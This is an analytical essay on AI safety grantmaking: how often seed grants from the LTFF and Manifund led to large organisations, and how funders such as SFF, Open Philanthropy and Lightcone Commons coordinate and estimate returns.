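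None of the three grants clearly kept someone in AI safety who would otherwise have left. Other teams had expressed interest in Bloom, and Long would have been an expert in AI consciousness in any job. Lin, a newcomer with a good career elsewhere, was the most likely to leave.

A fair test would involve following similar people who applied for similar grants and were turned down. Lin's two requests to Manifund come closest, since he got a little money in 2023 and none in 2024. After the second request, he covered the costs himself until other funders contributed. By then he had a working site and a respected collaborator, so he may have been more willing to wait than he would have been a year earlier. But he had also built the first version before anyone paid him, so he probably would not have stopped without the $2,500.

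## Early grants that did not lead to a large organisation

Manifund named the grants to Neuronpedia, Joseph Bloom and Robert Long as successes after seeing how they turned out. A list made this way has survivorship bias because it leaves out similar grants that weren't followed by anything impressive, so it can't show how often such grants work. For the list in Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, the writer asked the AI system Claude to rank the programme's grants in hindsight and used six of its top eight.

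Probably fewer than one in ten seed grants in AI safety have led to a large organisation. The rest did not necessarily fail, since most of the LTFF's grants supported individuals for a few months of research or study and were never aimed at growth.

### What the LTFF paid for

Between January 2022 and April 2023, the LTFF accepted about 37% of applications and made 327 grants. Bergal and colleagues describe 261 grants from this period in a line each, but don't sort them into organisations and individuals. Judging by the descriptions, about 40 paid for an organisation, a training programme, an event or a local group. The other 220 or so (about 85%) supported individuals and small research teams. The smallest was $745 to help someone take part in a training programme, and one of the largest was $180,000 for John Wentworth to do a year of alignment research.

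Only six of the 261 grants were clearly for starting a new organisation. They supported Manifold Markets, an alignment research company, a London group that hoped to increase the number of AI safety researchers tenfold, a hardware lab, the interpretability group Leap Laboratories, and a weekend for possible co-founders of a data-collection group. They totalled about $709,000, less than 6% of what the fund paid out. The LTFF had also approved, but not yet paid, $98,000 for Jeffrey Ladish to start Palisade Research, which assesses risks from AI and explains them to the public.

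The fund then became more selective. Over the next 11 months, it made 141 grants and accepted 19% of applications, or 24% of those that passed initial screening, according to Linchuan Zhang and colleagues. If the managers could tell good projects from bad ones, a smaller share of these grants should have failed. A success rate based on grants from 2022 may therefore be too low for later years.

### How often a large organisation followed

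Nobody has published the share of seed grants that were followed by an organisation that raised more than $1 million. A rough estimate is possible for Manifund's first year, 2023, when it made grants to 54 projects, not counting those funded through a separate prize scheme.

Two of the 54 projects clearly meet the test. Timaeus raised more than $1 million from SFF alone, and Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. ChinaTalk, Neuronpedia and Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, may also have passed $1 million, but their published figures don't show whether they did. The total is therefore between two and five, or 4–9%. Apollo Research would add one more, but it had already raised about $2 million when Manifund's regrantors funded it.

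Some of the 54 projects were unrelated to AI. Manifund filed 27 projects under technical AI safety and 10 under AI governance, with some in both, so the two categories included at most 37 projects. If all five candidates count, the share among AI projects could be 14% or a little more.

The same test gives a much lower figure for the LTFF. At least three of its grantees from 2022 and early 2023 founded or co-founded an organisation that later raised more than $1 million. Marius Hobbhahn started Apollo, and Long, who was approved for $10,840 for a workshop on AI consciousness, started Eleos. Oliver Zhang, who received $3,600 in February 2022 to run a mentorship programme, co-founded the Center for AI Safety, to which Open Philanthropy gave about $5 million late that year. These three grants are about 1% of the grants the fund described. MATS doesn't count, because Open Philanthropy had already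 committed about $1.2 million to it. If all six of the new organisations and Palisade later passed $1 million, the share would still be about 4%.

Grant size doesn't explain the gap, since the average was about $37,000 at both funds. The LTFF paid for a lot of study and early research, which rarely leads to an organisation within a few years. Manifund has also searched its own record for successes, while no one seems to have followed up all of the LTFF's grantees. Some of them may have founded organisations since, and 52 asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, so the LTFF figure is closer to a minimum than a best guess.

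The threshold also favours expensive work. A team of five or six people testing AI models would spend about $1 million a year, based on Apollo's estimate of its costs. A philosopher or a podcast host might never need that much.

These percentages can't be added across funders, because two funders can count the same success. Manifund lists its $25,000 regrant to Bloom among its best, but the LTFF had already approved $50,000 in February 2023, five months earlier, for six months of his research. Thomas Larsen, who assessed that application for the LTFF, expected that without the grant Bloom would look for other funding and then for an engineering job at an AI safety organisation.

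### Sempere's check on the 2018–2019 grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is the best available test of ordinary seed grants. It examines every grant from the LTFF's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whether or not the grant became well known. By the time of the review, each grantee had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere was surprised that neither the LTFF nor one of its large donors had already done such a review.

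Most of the grants came from the second round. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), that round paid $875,150 to 21 grantees. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived after applications had closed, and the managers reopened them for two weeks.

Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee, then judged how the project had gone compared with what one could have expected. The results cover 23 grants:

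| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected, which is 48% of the grants and 41% of the money. Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40%, which seems slightly too low. If the six grants with unknown outcomes all went well, the share of successful grants would be 74%.

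Those six cases received more than a third of the money, averaging about $48,000 each, compared with $30,000 for the others. Sempere at first took silence as a sign of failure, but after following up some of the grants, found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Sempere acknowledges other limits. He did the review quickly, aiming to get most of the value of a longer one in a fraction of the time, and relied almost entirely on public information, though the LTFF's managers sometimes knew more than they published. He also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Outsiders can't check most of the individual assessments, which remain private because a harsh and possibly mistaken public verdict could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk.

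The review also measures success against expectations, so a modest project that did what it promised scores better than an ambitious one that fell short. It doesn't show how many grants led to large organisations, but it suggests that outright failure was less common than people might assume from a list of famous grantees. Sempere found clear failure in only three of 23 cases, although some of the unknown cases may also be failures.

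Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed did noticeably better. This suggests a model in which people first work for free to show what they can do and then get paid. Sempere notes that this model has tradeoffs, and one is presumably that it excludes people who can't afford to work for free.

### Work that had no need to grow

The LTFF gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI alignment and is one of the two grantees Sempere discusses by name. His videos had about 20,000 views each at the time, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that it's hard to know whether the viewers went on to do anything about AI safety.

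Miles never turned this work into a large organisation. The fund, which calls itself his first significant funder, later gave him $121,575 for a year, including $71,000 for his own pay. Zhang and colleagues still thought the videos were very good value, though they criticised him for making so few and doubted that his other projects were as useful. The original $39,000 was not a failed attempt to found an organisation, because that was not the purpose of the grant.

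Sempere's other example, Kocherga, was a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. According to its organiser, a $50,000 grant kept it open until 2020, when it became financially independent. It was still holding 8 to 12 online events a week in 2021. The grant rescued an existing organisation, and the best result was for it to stop needing grants. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected.

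Research grants can also succeed without producing an organisation. The LTFF gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent computing power for his first technical AI safety project, which tested whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. The resulting paper found that they often don't, even when they seem to have the knowledge they need.

The LTFF paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. Smith and Hoagy Cunningham, another LTFF grantee, helped show that sparse autoencoders can find understandable features in language models. Zhang thinks this research and similar work at Anthropic were among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who saw a draft of the report strongly disagreed, arguing that Anthropic's version was much more valuable because only it gave others enough evidence to build on. If that's right,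 the LTFF's grants were largely replaceable, since Anthropic published at about the same time. Zhang also believes that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid for such work. If so, their projects ended without becoming organisations, but the researchers stayed in the field.

Not every small project can be called useful. The cases above are convincing because the recipient had a definite task and someone can check the result. Grants that paid people to learn are harder to judge. Gabriel Mukobi, for example, received $40,680 towards a master's degree, published several papers, finished a term early and won places on four PhD programmes. These are good signs, but several of them would look much the same for a strong student who had paid the fees some other way.

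### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme in which people work on research projects in small teams, often alongside a degree or job. Like MATS, it tries to bring new researchers into the field. In June 2022 the LTFF gave MATS $316,000, and six months later it gave the camp $72,500 for participants' stipends. The LTFF also funded some participants directly, including Jacques Thibodeau, who received $22,000 to continue a project begun at the camp. Open Philanthropy later committed tens of millions of dollars to MATS, while the camp nearly closed.

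By the time AI Safety Camp was raising money for its tenth edition, it had frozen a year's salary for three staff and lost its operations coordinator. Its *Funding case* warned that donations would decide whether the edition went ahead or the camp stopped indefinitely. The edition went ahead, according to organiser Remmelt Ellen's final report, and an eleventh followed. For the twelfth, Ellen asked for at least $20,000 and ideally $90,000 in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*. SFF offered to match donations until the end of March 2026, with up to $50,000 still available when the camp advertised the offer.

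The organisers' relationship with Open Philanthropy partly explains why the camp stayed small. In a discussion of the camp's funding, one organiser wrote that another group had needed to adopt research topics that Open Philanthropy's staff liked, and that the camp was unwilling to do this. The organiser had also publicly criticised Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies, and admitted that the criticism had not helped.

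Funders may also have doubted AI Safety Camp's quality. In the comments on an appeal by the camp, one reader put the chance that funders had a good reason for declining at more than 30%. The reader had heard from colleagues that the camp used to be good, but had no particular reason to believe it still was.

The camp preliminarily estimated that it produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000. MATS cost about $59,000 per fellow in 2025, whether or not the fellow stayed in the field. The comparison isn't quite fair, because MATS pays for housing, meals and a lot of computing. The evidence about the camp also came largely from former participants. A commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* said one report on the programme was based mostly on asking alumni what they had thought of the camp and what they were doing now. The commenter wasn't surprised that many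 had liked it and now made up a significant part of the field.

AI Safety Camp lists at least ten alumni who have founded organisations, including a co-founder of BlueDot Impact. This is not enough evidence to credit the camp with BlueDot, just as MATS can't be credited with Apollo. But a funder that counts alumni's organisations in favour of MATS should do the same for the camp. The camp's budget is a poor measure of what its early funding achieved.

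### Apart Research

Open Philanthropy made small first grants to both Apart Research and MATS, two programmes for new researchers, but only MATS became large. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2022)* records two grants to Apart, totalling $130,050, for four hackathons (short events where participants try out small research projects). Manifund's regrantors added $10,000 for five hackathons in 2023. Open Philanthropy's first grants to MATS, made about a year before its grants to Apart, totalled $195,000.

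Apart Research grew for a while. By spring 2025 it had eight full-time staff and had received several general grants of between $90,000 and $400,000. It then ran short of money and appealed on Manifund for $954,800, enough to operate for about a year, warning that it might otherwise have to disband its team.

A donor who had given Apart about $300 asked on the EA Forum how an established group could suddenly need funding. In *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?*, Apart replied that it had been confident of another LTFF grant because it had done better than expected with the last one. It said its application was the second-highest rated of those its LTFF investigator had handled, but the fund was too short of money to make a grant that large. Apart also said that Open Philanthropy had engaged with it less than hoped, and that slow decisions had left it little time to look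 elsewhere.

We have only Apart's side of this, and Open Philanthropy may have thought other programmes were better. But the account describes a real difficulty for an organisation that has outgrown small grants. A fund that can easily pay for a $30,000 hackathon would struggle to pay eight salaries, and only a few larger funders support this kind of work. If they decline, a good record with small funders won't keep the organisation funded at its new size.

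Donors on Manifund gave about $135,000, or 14% of Apart's goal. The regrantor Richard Ngo gave $100,000 of this. He wrote that hands-on experimentation was probably the best form of outreach for AI safety and that Apart had done it very well. Apart also took donations through its own website, so it may have raised more.

Apart survived, though probably with a smaller team. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* lists four to eight staff in November 2025, and more than 42 research events and 22 peer-reviewed papers by 2026. It also lists a total of $619,921 raised by July 2025, which seems low compared with Apart's own description of its grants. Esben Kran, Apart's founder, became chairman and interim chief executive while building Seldon, a for-profit sister organisation. In a later appeal, Apart said it was working at capacity and wanted to hire in 2026.

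The first grants paid for four hackathons, and Apart went on to hold dozens more, so the grants were not a failure. Some participants later found jobs at places such as METR and Anthropic, but it is uncertain how many of them would have done so without Apart.

### Ought

Ought was a non-profit that tried to apply ideas from AI alignment to practical tools. The LTFF supported it in two successive rounds, including $50,000 in April 2019. According to the fund's explanation of the second grant, Ought already received almost all its funding from two other sources, and the LTFF wanted to help it become less dependent on them. The grant therefore wasn't seed money in the usual sense. The managers kept it small because they thought Ought was having more trouble finding staff than money.

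In 2023 Ought turned its main product, the research assistant Elicit, into a separate company. A count of successful grants can therefore easily misjudge Ought in either direction. Searching for a large organisation called Ought in 2026 would lead someone to record a failure, while tracing Elicit back through a list of early grants might lead them to credit the LTFF. Two larger donors were already providing nearly all of the funding.

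### Three grants that did not suit Manifund's programme

A seed funder can also miss its purpose by supporting organisations that have already grown. In the 2025 review that praised the Timaeus grant, Richardson names three regrants that suited Manifund's programme less well. Richardson admired the organisations that received them, so the criticism was mostly about whether regranting was the right way to fund them.

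The first was $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, to try out a new test of AI models. Epoch already had significant funding from Open Philanthropy and SFF. The proposal was largely confidential, so other funders could learn little from it. Richardson also worried that such tests might speed up AI development, because companies can use them to train their models. Richardson would have preferred Aschenbrenner to spread the money over several smaller projects.

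The second grant was $250,000 from Dan Hendrycks to AI Frontiers, a new publication from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks runs. Richardson liked the articles but pointed out that donors who want to support Hendrycks's own work can give to the centre directly. Donors to a regranting programme pay for the regrantor's ability to find good work elsewhere.

Hendrycks objected to the example because AI Frontiers was only a couple of weeks old. He suggested that Manifund instead judge his earlier grant for the WMDP benchmark, which had similar features and a longer record. The benchmark tests whether AI models have knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. A year later, Manifund listed that $190,000 grant among its successes, saying the benchmark had become the standard one for research on making models forget dangerous knowledge. Hendrycks was right that it was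 too early to judge AI Frontiers by its results, but he didn't answer Richardson's main objection, because a good result wouldn't show that the project needed a regrantor to find it.

The third was $100,000 from Adam Gleave to SaferAI, a French organisation that works on AI risk management. Richardson thought its leaders might be too inexperienced to grow it as quickly as planned, a concern Gleave had also raised. If an organisation lacks both money and management experience, more money alone may not help much. SaferAI also had several other funders.

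Gleave continued to support the grant, replying that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups to have made progress in the EU, and the only one he could think of in France. It also couldn't accept money from Open Philanthropy, which left it with few other sources of funding. This is a stronger reply than Hendrycks's because it explains why another funder might not have stepped in. It doesn't remove the worry about growing too fast, although Richardson was less concerned about one likely use of the money, starting to pay SaferAI's executive director.

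Austin Chen observed that in each of the three cases, a single, very busy regrantor had given at least $100,000 to an organisation that already had plenty of money. Manifund had noticed something similar in 2023, when it gave five well-known experts budgets of up to about $400,000 each. Much of this money was unspent until the last weeks of the year, when Hendrycks, Gleave and Evan Hubinger recommended so many grants that Manifund had to refuse two it would otherwise have approved. Manifund doubted that the best opportunities had all appeared in December.

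Chen didn't want to turn the pattern into a rule, since an established organisation can sometimes make better use of extra money than a new one. The regrantors with smaller budgets, about $50,000 each, were generally more active in 2023. They also started more of the grants themselves, 11 compared with five.

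## How first funders and later funders respond to one another

A funder considering a project has to judge how good it is and how much more money it needs. An earlier grant affects both judgements. It shows that another funder thought the project worth backing, which can attract later funders, but it also reduces how much more money the project needs. Funders can also react to a grant they only expect a larger funder to make.

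### How an endorsement spreads

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes about AI and has been an SFF recommender three times, advises donors to look for good work they know about first-hand. He argues that such donors provide "social proof" for people who can't judge the work themselves. Jesse Hoogland believes Manifund's public backing helped Timaeus in this way when SFF considered its application.

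Social proof is weaker evidence when funders copy one another. If a second funder gives because the first did, and a third gives because the other two did, all three grants rest on the first funder's judgement. EA Funds had a related problem with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one of its main donors. Several fund managers thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than EA Funds' leadership or the responsible grantmaker at Open Philanthropy thought necessary. If a manager approves a project partly because they expect Open Philanthropy to like it, a later grant from Open Philanthropy does little to confirm that the manager was right.

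An early grant can also count against a project. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* warns applicants that an early grant can hurt the reputation of both the recipient and the person who recommended it if evaluators in SFF's main round later think poorly of the grant.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

Manifund uses the term "funder chicken" for when each funder waits for another to pay, to save its own money. Suppose two funders each think a project deserves $100,000, and each would pay all of it if the other refused. Whichever waits longer saves $100,000. If both wait, the project starts late or not at all. In 2023, several funders told Apollo Research they had held back for this kind of reason.

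Mowshowitz describes doing something similar as a recommender in SFF's 2025 round, when he gave low priority to programmes that develop new talent, partly because he expected others to favour them. This is sensible if the others do step in, but they don't always; Apart Research, for example, nearly had to disband that spring.

A donor who wants every dollar to have a counterfactual effect may also refuse to give until an organisation is in danger of losing an important project. Mowshowitz objects that this rewards organisations for putting their best work at risk and punishes those that protect it. If all donors follow this rule, good organisations are also always short of money, even though each donor can truthfully say that its own grant was decisive.

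Large funders sometimes limit their grants to avoid making a grantee dependent on them. Open Philanthropy wrote that it typically avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding. If it had applied this limit strictly, each dollar from a small donor would have allowed Open Philanthropy to give one more. But it made many exceptions, including MATS, and Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder of Resolution.

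### When the later funder gives less

Suppose a small fund gives a project $50,000, and a large funder that would have given $200,000 now gives $150,000. The small fund's money then replaces $50,000 of the large funder's, and the project still ends up with $200,000.

An anonymous grantee described a case like this from around the start of 2023. The group was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy when it received $200,000 in SFF Speculation Grants. Open Philanthropy then agreed to cover the lower of the group's proposed budgets, minus the $200,000. The grantee understood why Open Philanthropy didn't want to pay the full amount, but objected that it hadn't talked to SFF first. In effect, SFF's money had paid for something else that Open Philanthropy wanted.

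The person who first made the story public accused Open Philanthropy of cutting a grant it had already promised, but later withdrew the accusation. An Open Philanthropy employee couldn't identify the case, but agreed that after agreeing to support something, a funder generally shouldn't reduce its own grant by the full amount of another funder's.

Neel Nanda, who later mentored Joseph Bloom, thought it could be reasonable for a funder to deduct the full amount a grantee had received elsewhere. Open Philanthropy had once done this with a grant to him. The grant was for a fixed period of research, and he wouldn't have worked longer for more money. He added that extra money can do harm when it leads a project to grow too fast. But he also saw that deductions give grantees a reason to hide their other funding and small funders a reason to avoid anything Open Philanthropy might support.

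Oliver Habryka, who has recommended grants for several funds, uses a compromise when coordinating with a funder of similar size, in which each pays half of what it thinks the project should receive in total. If one funder favours $100,000 and the other $150,000, they pay $50,000 and $75,000, and the project gets $125,000. This only works if the funders talk to each other, and a small funder often doesn't know that a larger one is considering the same project.

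### Speculation Grants

SFF's Speculation Grants, which are recommended by people called speculators, give a project money early without changing the total recommended for it in the main round. If a speculator has already approved $50,000 and the recommended total is $200,000, SFF recommends only the remaining $150,000. If the recommended total is $20,000, the project keeps its $50,000 and gets nothing more. The deduction doesn't affect another donor's priorities as long as Jaan Tallinn pays for both grants.

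The speculator's budget then changes according to what the round thinks of the grant. SFF explains this with a speculator called Alice, who starts with a budget of $200,000 and recommends a grant of $50,000, leaving $150,000:

1. The round's recommenders estimate how valuable Alice's grant was compared with the best use of money in the round. In the example, her $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 spent in the best way. If Alice is also a recommender, SFF leaves out her own estimates.
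2. Tallinn decides how much to add to the speculators' budgets in total. In the example, he chooses three times the combined value of their grants.
3. Alice's budget therefore grows by $99,000, to $249,000.

Alice's budget only measures how much SFF plans to listen to her, and none of the money is her own. With these numbers, she would get her $50,000 back if the round valued the grant at about $16,700, so she can be wrong fairly often without using up her budget. The speculators' combined budget grew from an initial $4 million to about $20 million by February 2025.

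The system removes one reason for funder chicken, because a speculator who expects the main round to like a project gains by funding it first. However, it rewards the value of a grant rather than its counterfactual effect, so Alice gains as much from a project the round would have funded anyway as from an equally good one that would have collapsed without her. She is free to spend her budget on an unusual project, but she may do worse with it if the recommenders don't see its merits.

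Early funding sometimes increases the amount a project receives, as well as delivering it sooner. In a 2023 round worth $21.29 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported $2.51 million in early funding beyond what its recommenders thought the projects should get. This included a grant Tallinn made to MIT on his own initiative. The recipients would not have received the rest from that round without a speculator.

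Organisations can come to rely on these early grants. Habryka told Chen in 2026 that SFF had suddenly stopped Speculation Grants to advocacy groups, when about 25 of them were expecting money. He guessed that this delayed $3 million to $10 million in funding. His account is one-sided, since he was about to launch an alternative to SFF's rounds.

### The S-process

The S-process (short for "simulation process") lets funders see one another's plans before they commit any money. Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Habryka developed it, according to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*.

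Each recommender first decides how valuable the next dollar would be to each applicant. This value usually falls as an applicant gets more money, so a recommender might want to give one project its first $50,000, then switch to another, and return to the first later. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) calls these judgements marginal utility functions. Funders make similar judgements about the recommenders, deciding whose advice should direct their first dollar and when to start following someone else's. Software then works out which grants would result from any budget, so a funder can compare giving $1 million with giving $2 million before choosing either, or decide to give nothing.

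Habryka now runs Lightcone Commons, which offers the same process to any large donor. According to *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), if one funder wants a project to have $100,000 and another wants it to have $150,000, they share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets for the round, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone. The project gets $150,000, more than it would under Habryka's informal compromise.

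Sharing costs makes waiting less tempting. In the earlier example, a small fund values a project at $50,000 and a large funder values it at $200,000. If the small fund is giving away $1 million in the round and the large funder $9 million, the small fund pays a tenth of the first $50,000, or $5,000. Pretending not to want the project would save it only that $5,000, compared with the $50,000 it would have paid for making the first grant alone.

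Pretending to have little interest in a project is still a problem. Habryka told Chen that recommenders may rank a project low because they expect others to fund it, which leaves more money for their own favourites. One defence is that funders decide last, so they can read each recommender's reasoning and give less money to anyone who seems to be gaming the system.

The process can also settle differences only between funders who take part. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve places for recommenders but a single funder, Tallinn. That round could divide his money according to recommenders' different views, but it couldn't stop him and Open Philanthropy from each waiting for the other.

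### Repaying the first funder

Lightcone Commons also has direct grantors, who can approve money between rounds. If one of them gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to the project goes back into the grantor's budget. Unlike a successful speculator at SFF, the grantor normally gets back only what they spent, though Habryka encourages funders to add more for especially good grants. He also suggests partly repaying grantors whose projects were nearly funded in the round.

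A participant in an online discussion of Manifund's work proposed extending repayment to funders who don't use the same platform. If a small fund gave a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gave it $500,000, the project would repay the small fund's $50,000 from the larger grant. Small funders would then have a reason to support projects they expect Coefficient Giving to like, instead of avoiding them. Another participant wanted any donor who had backed an excellent project early to be repaid, whether or not the donor had joined a scheme.

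Applied to the project in the running example, the different arrangements give these results:

| What the large funder does | Small fund pays | Large funder pays | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the first grant | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Deducts the first grant | $50,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Shares the cost through the S-process | $5,000 | $195,000 | $200,000 |
| Repays the first grant out of its own | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

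With repayment, the small fund can reuse the same $50,000 as long as larger funders keep approving its choices. It loses the money only when no larger funder backs the project. This makes sense if small funders are faster than large ones, since the project gets money several months sooner and the small fund gives up little.

The disadvantage is that repayment favours projects that appeal to large funders. A small fund that depended on being repaid would have little reason to support AI Safety Camp, which had publicly criticised Open Philanthropy, or SaferAI, which couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money. Small grants are also hardest to replace in these cases. A small fund could use the repaid money to take more of these risks, but the proposal doesn't require it to.

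### What changed in 2026

The LTFF closed in August 2026 mainly because of its managers' priorities and its host organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, wrote that he and the other managers had more valuable uses for their time. He thought its many small grants needed dedicated staff, but the fund relied on part-time managers. The grants that most excited him, including those to for-profit companies and for work close to political advocacy, were also often legally complicated or risky for CEA's reputation. Over time, he had begun to adapt to CEA in choosing which grants to consider.

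Parikh noted that many other funders had entered the field since 2017, but he did not argue that small grants had stopped being useful. He and his colleagues decided not to pass on the fund's name, because they thought its record reflected the judgement of particular people. They planned to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money themselves, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and to give the rest to a successor at EA Funds.

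The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, therefore began with its own seed grant of about $1 million. Unlike the LTFF, it has a full-time team, led by Lowe Lundin. It expects most of its grants to be below $150,000, with few above $300,000. At the LTFF's average of about $43,000, the seed grant would pay for about 23 grants, so the new fund needs to raise much more to replace the old one.

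Lightcone Commons is larger, and Habryka expected its first round to distribute $15–25 million, with recommendations due in October and further rounds about every three months. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders contributed another $10 million. This encouraged others to commit early, since the round could have lost half its money if they waited. Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, two anonymous donors at least $5 million between them, and the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund about $2 million each.

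Lightcone Commons has rules to keep funders from surprising one another. If one changes its plans at the end of a round, the others can respond, and the round closes only when every funder has approved its own final list. A funder that then fails to pay is barred from future rounds. No funder can block another's grant. Lightcone Commons imported applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so funders who might have found the same project separately can now see it in one place.

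Open Philanthropy had earlier stopped funding Habryka's work on systems for coordinating funders. In 2023 it gave his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, $2,590,000 for LessWrong and new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for its other work (Open Philanthropy, *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023*, 2023). Habryka says the loss of funding was a large part of why he stopped working on Lightspeed Grants, which he had built to bring in donors besides Tallinn. He thought it was reasonable for Open Philanthropy to see Tallinn as better placed to pay for the work. Even a system for coordinating funders can therefore lose support when one funder leaves another to pay for it.

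Coefficient Giving has moved towards larger first grants. Where it is confident in a team, it now wants to "bet big from the start", as it did with Resolution. In August 2026, it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, about as much as in all of 2025. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from this year. It also encourages existing grantees to ask for more. It recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

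A small funder can therefore add less when Coefficient Giving already knows a founder well, because the founder no longer needs a pilot grant to attract attention. But Coefficient Giving still expects to turn down many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. Small funders could support some of the proposals it turns down.

### Do seed grants matter more as money arrives?

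Staff at AI companies are expected to give away large sums as their shares become easier to sell. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to what people intend to give to charity. If a tenth of the lower figure went to AI safety, that would be more than three times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026.

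EA Funds argues that the field will then have too few organisations able to use the money. Many courses and fellowships train researchers, but far fewer programmes help people start organisations. New organisations also need time to hire staff and learn to manage them, so a group could be ready for a large grant in 2028 if it starts in 2026, but not if it waits until 2028. Coefficient Giving agrees that money given now is worth more than money given in two years, for much the same reason. Chen told Habryka that he has advised students who want to help distribute the new money to start projects that could use it instead.

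More money also means more people who might make the first grant. Suppose a seed grant once had a 50% chance of deciding whether an organisation would exist, and new funders reduce this to 20%. Each new organisation would then have to be two and a half times as valuable as before for the grant to do as much good. So even if EA Funds is right that new organisations have become more valuable, its own grants may not have.

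The effect of the new donors will depend largely on how they give. If they mostly make large grants to established groups, they will increase the value of new organisations without making seed grants any easier to replace. If they hire regrantors or join Lightcone Commons, a good founder could have several possible first funders. Coefficient Giving's change of practice could have both effects, since it has made much more money available to organisations that succeed but has also begun to start some organisations itself.

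Funding can also have short gaps even when the total is large. The LTFF closed in August 2026, and its successor warned that it would be slow to respond in its first few months. Lightcone Commons stopped taking applications for its first round on 23 August and expected to answer later applicants by about 23 January. Its direct grantors could act sooner, but Habryka expected them to make few grants during the first round. A founder who needed $25,000 that September could still try Manifund or BlueDot Impact, but probably had fewer places to apply than the field's total funding would suggest.

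## How seed funders calculate their returns

Anyone who wants to repay early funders, or give the best of them larger budgets, needs a way to measure what their grants achieved. Manifund uses a method from venture capital, where an early investor's return depends on what the company is worth later. By this measure, its 2023 grant to Timaeus has returned 53 times its value. Estimating what the grant changed can instead give a return of 25 times or 3 times, depending mainly on a probability that nobody can measure well.

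### The 53-fold return

A non-profit has no shares, so Manifund imagines that Timaeus sold its donors "impact equity", a stake in the credit for whatever it went on to achieve. The calculation has three steps:

1. Resolution, which Timaeus merged into, received a grant of $160 million in 2026. Manifund credits Timaeus with only 20% of this, or $32 million, in case Geoffrey Irving deserves much of the credit.
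2. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Dividing $32 million by this gives 53.
3. Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000 of the 2023 money. Multiplied by 53, their stake is now worth $7.6 million.

Manifund had spent $5.2 million on regranting by then, so it argues that this one grant would more than pay back the whole programme.

Manifund assumes that all donations in a year form one funding round and that organisations sell the same percentage of their impact equity every year. The second assumption makes it possible to compare valuations using only the money raised. For example, if Timaeus sold 10% of its impact equity each time, it was worth about $6 million in 2023 and its part of Resolution was worth $320 million in 2026. The ratio between the two valuations is 53 for any constant percentage.

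The donors' stake would not have grown that much, though. When a startup sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller part of it. Timaeus also raised money in 2024 and 2025, so there were three later rounds. If each had sold 10% of the organisation, the 2023 donors would have kept 73% of their original stake, for a return of 39 times. At 20% a round, the return would be 27 times and Manifund's stake would be worth $3.9 million, which is less than the programme cost.

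The size of the final grant is also uncertain, since only $108 million is unconditional, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Counting only that sum reduces the return to 36 times, even without the later rounds, and the stake to $5.15 million, just short of the $5.2 million. The 20% share is also a guess. A 50% share would give a return of 133 times, and a 5% share would give 13 times.

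Manifund bases its roughly tenfold return for Apollo Research on its estimate that Apollo raised $20 million from investors in 2026. Apollo had raised about $2.4 million by the end of 2023, which would make the return closer to eightfold. The early donors own none of the shares that Apollo's investors bought.

No buyer has offered the $7.6 million, though impact equity could have a real price if people traded it. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* describes a small trial in which investors funded 18 forecasting projects, hoping that grantmakers would later buy the credit for the successful ones. Five judges decided what each project was worth, and investors in the projects that collapsed lost their money. Few people have shown interest in doing this on a larger scale. *What happened to impact markets?*, an account from inside Manifund, mentions that nobody signed up for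 a conference session on the idea.

Scott Alexander also used venture capital as a model when he reviewed his own small grants programme on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, he estimates that startups from the programme are worth about $50 million. Very early investors usually get about 5%, which would be $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants went to would-be startups, so if the charitable projects did equally well, they would be worth another $10 million. The programme cost about $3 million, so the return would be about four times the cost. Alexander treats this as a "sanity check" and warns that much of the startup value came from one company.

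### What the multiple leaves out

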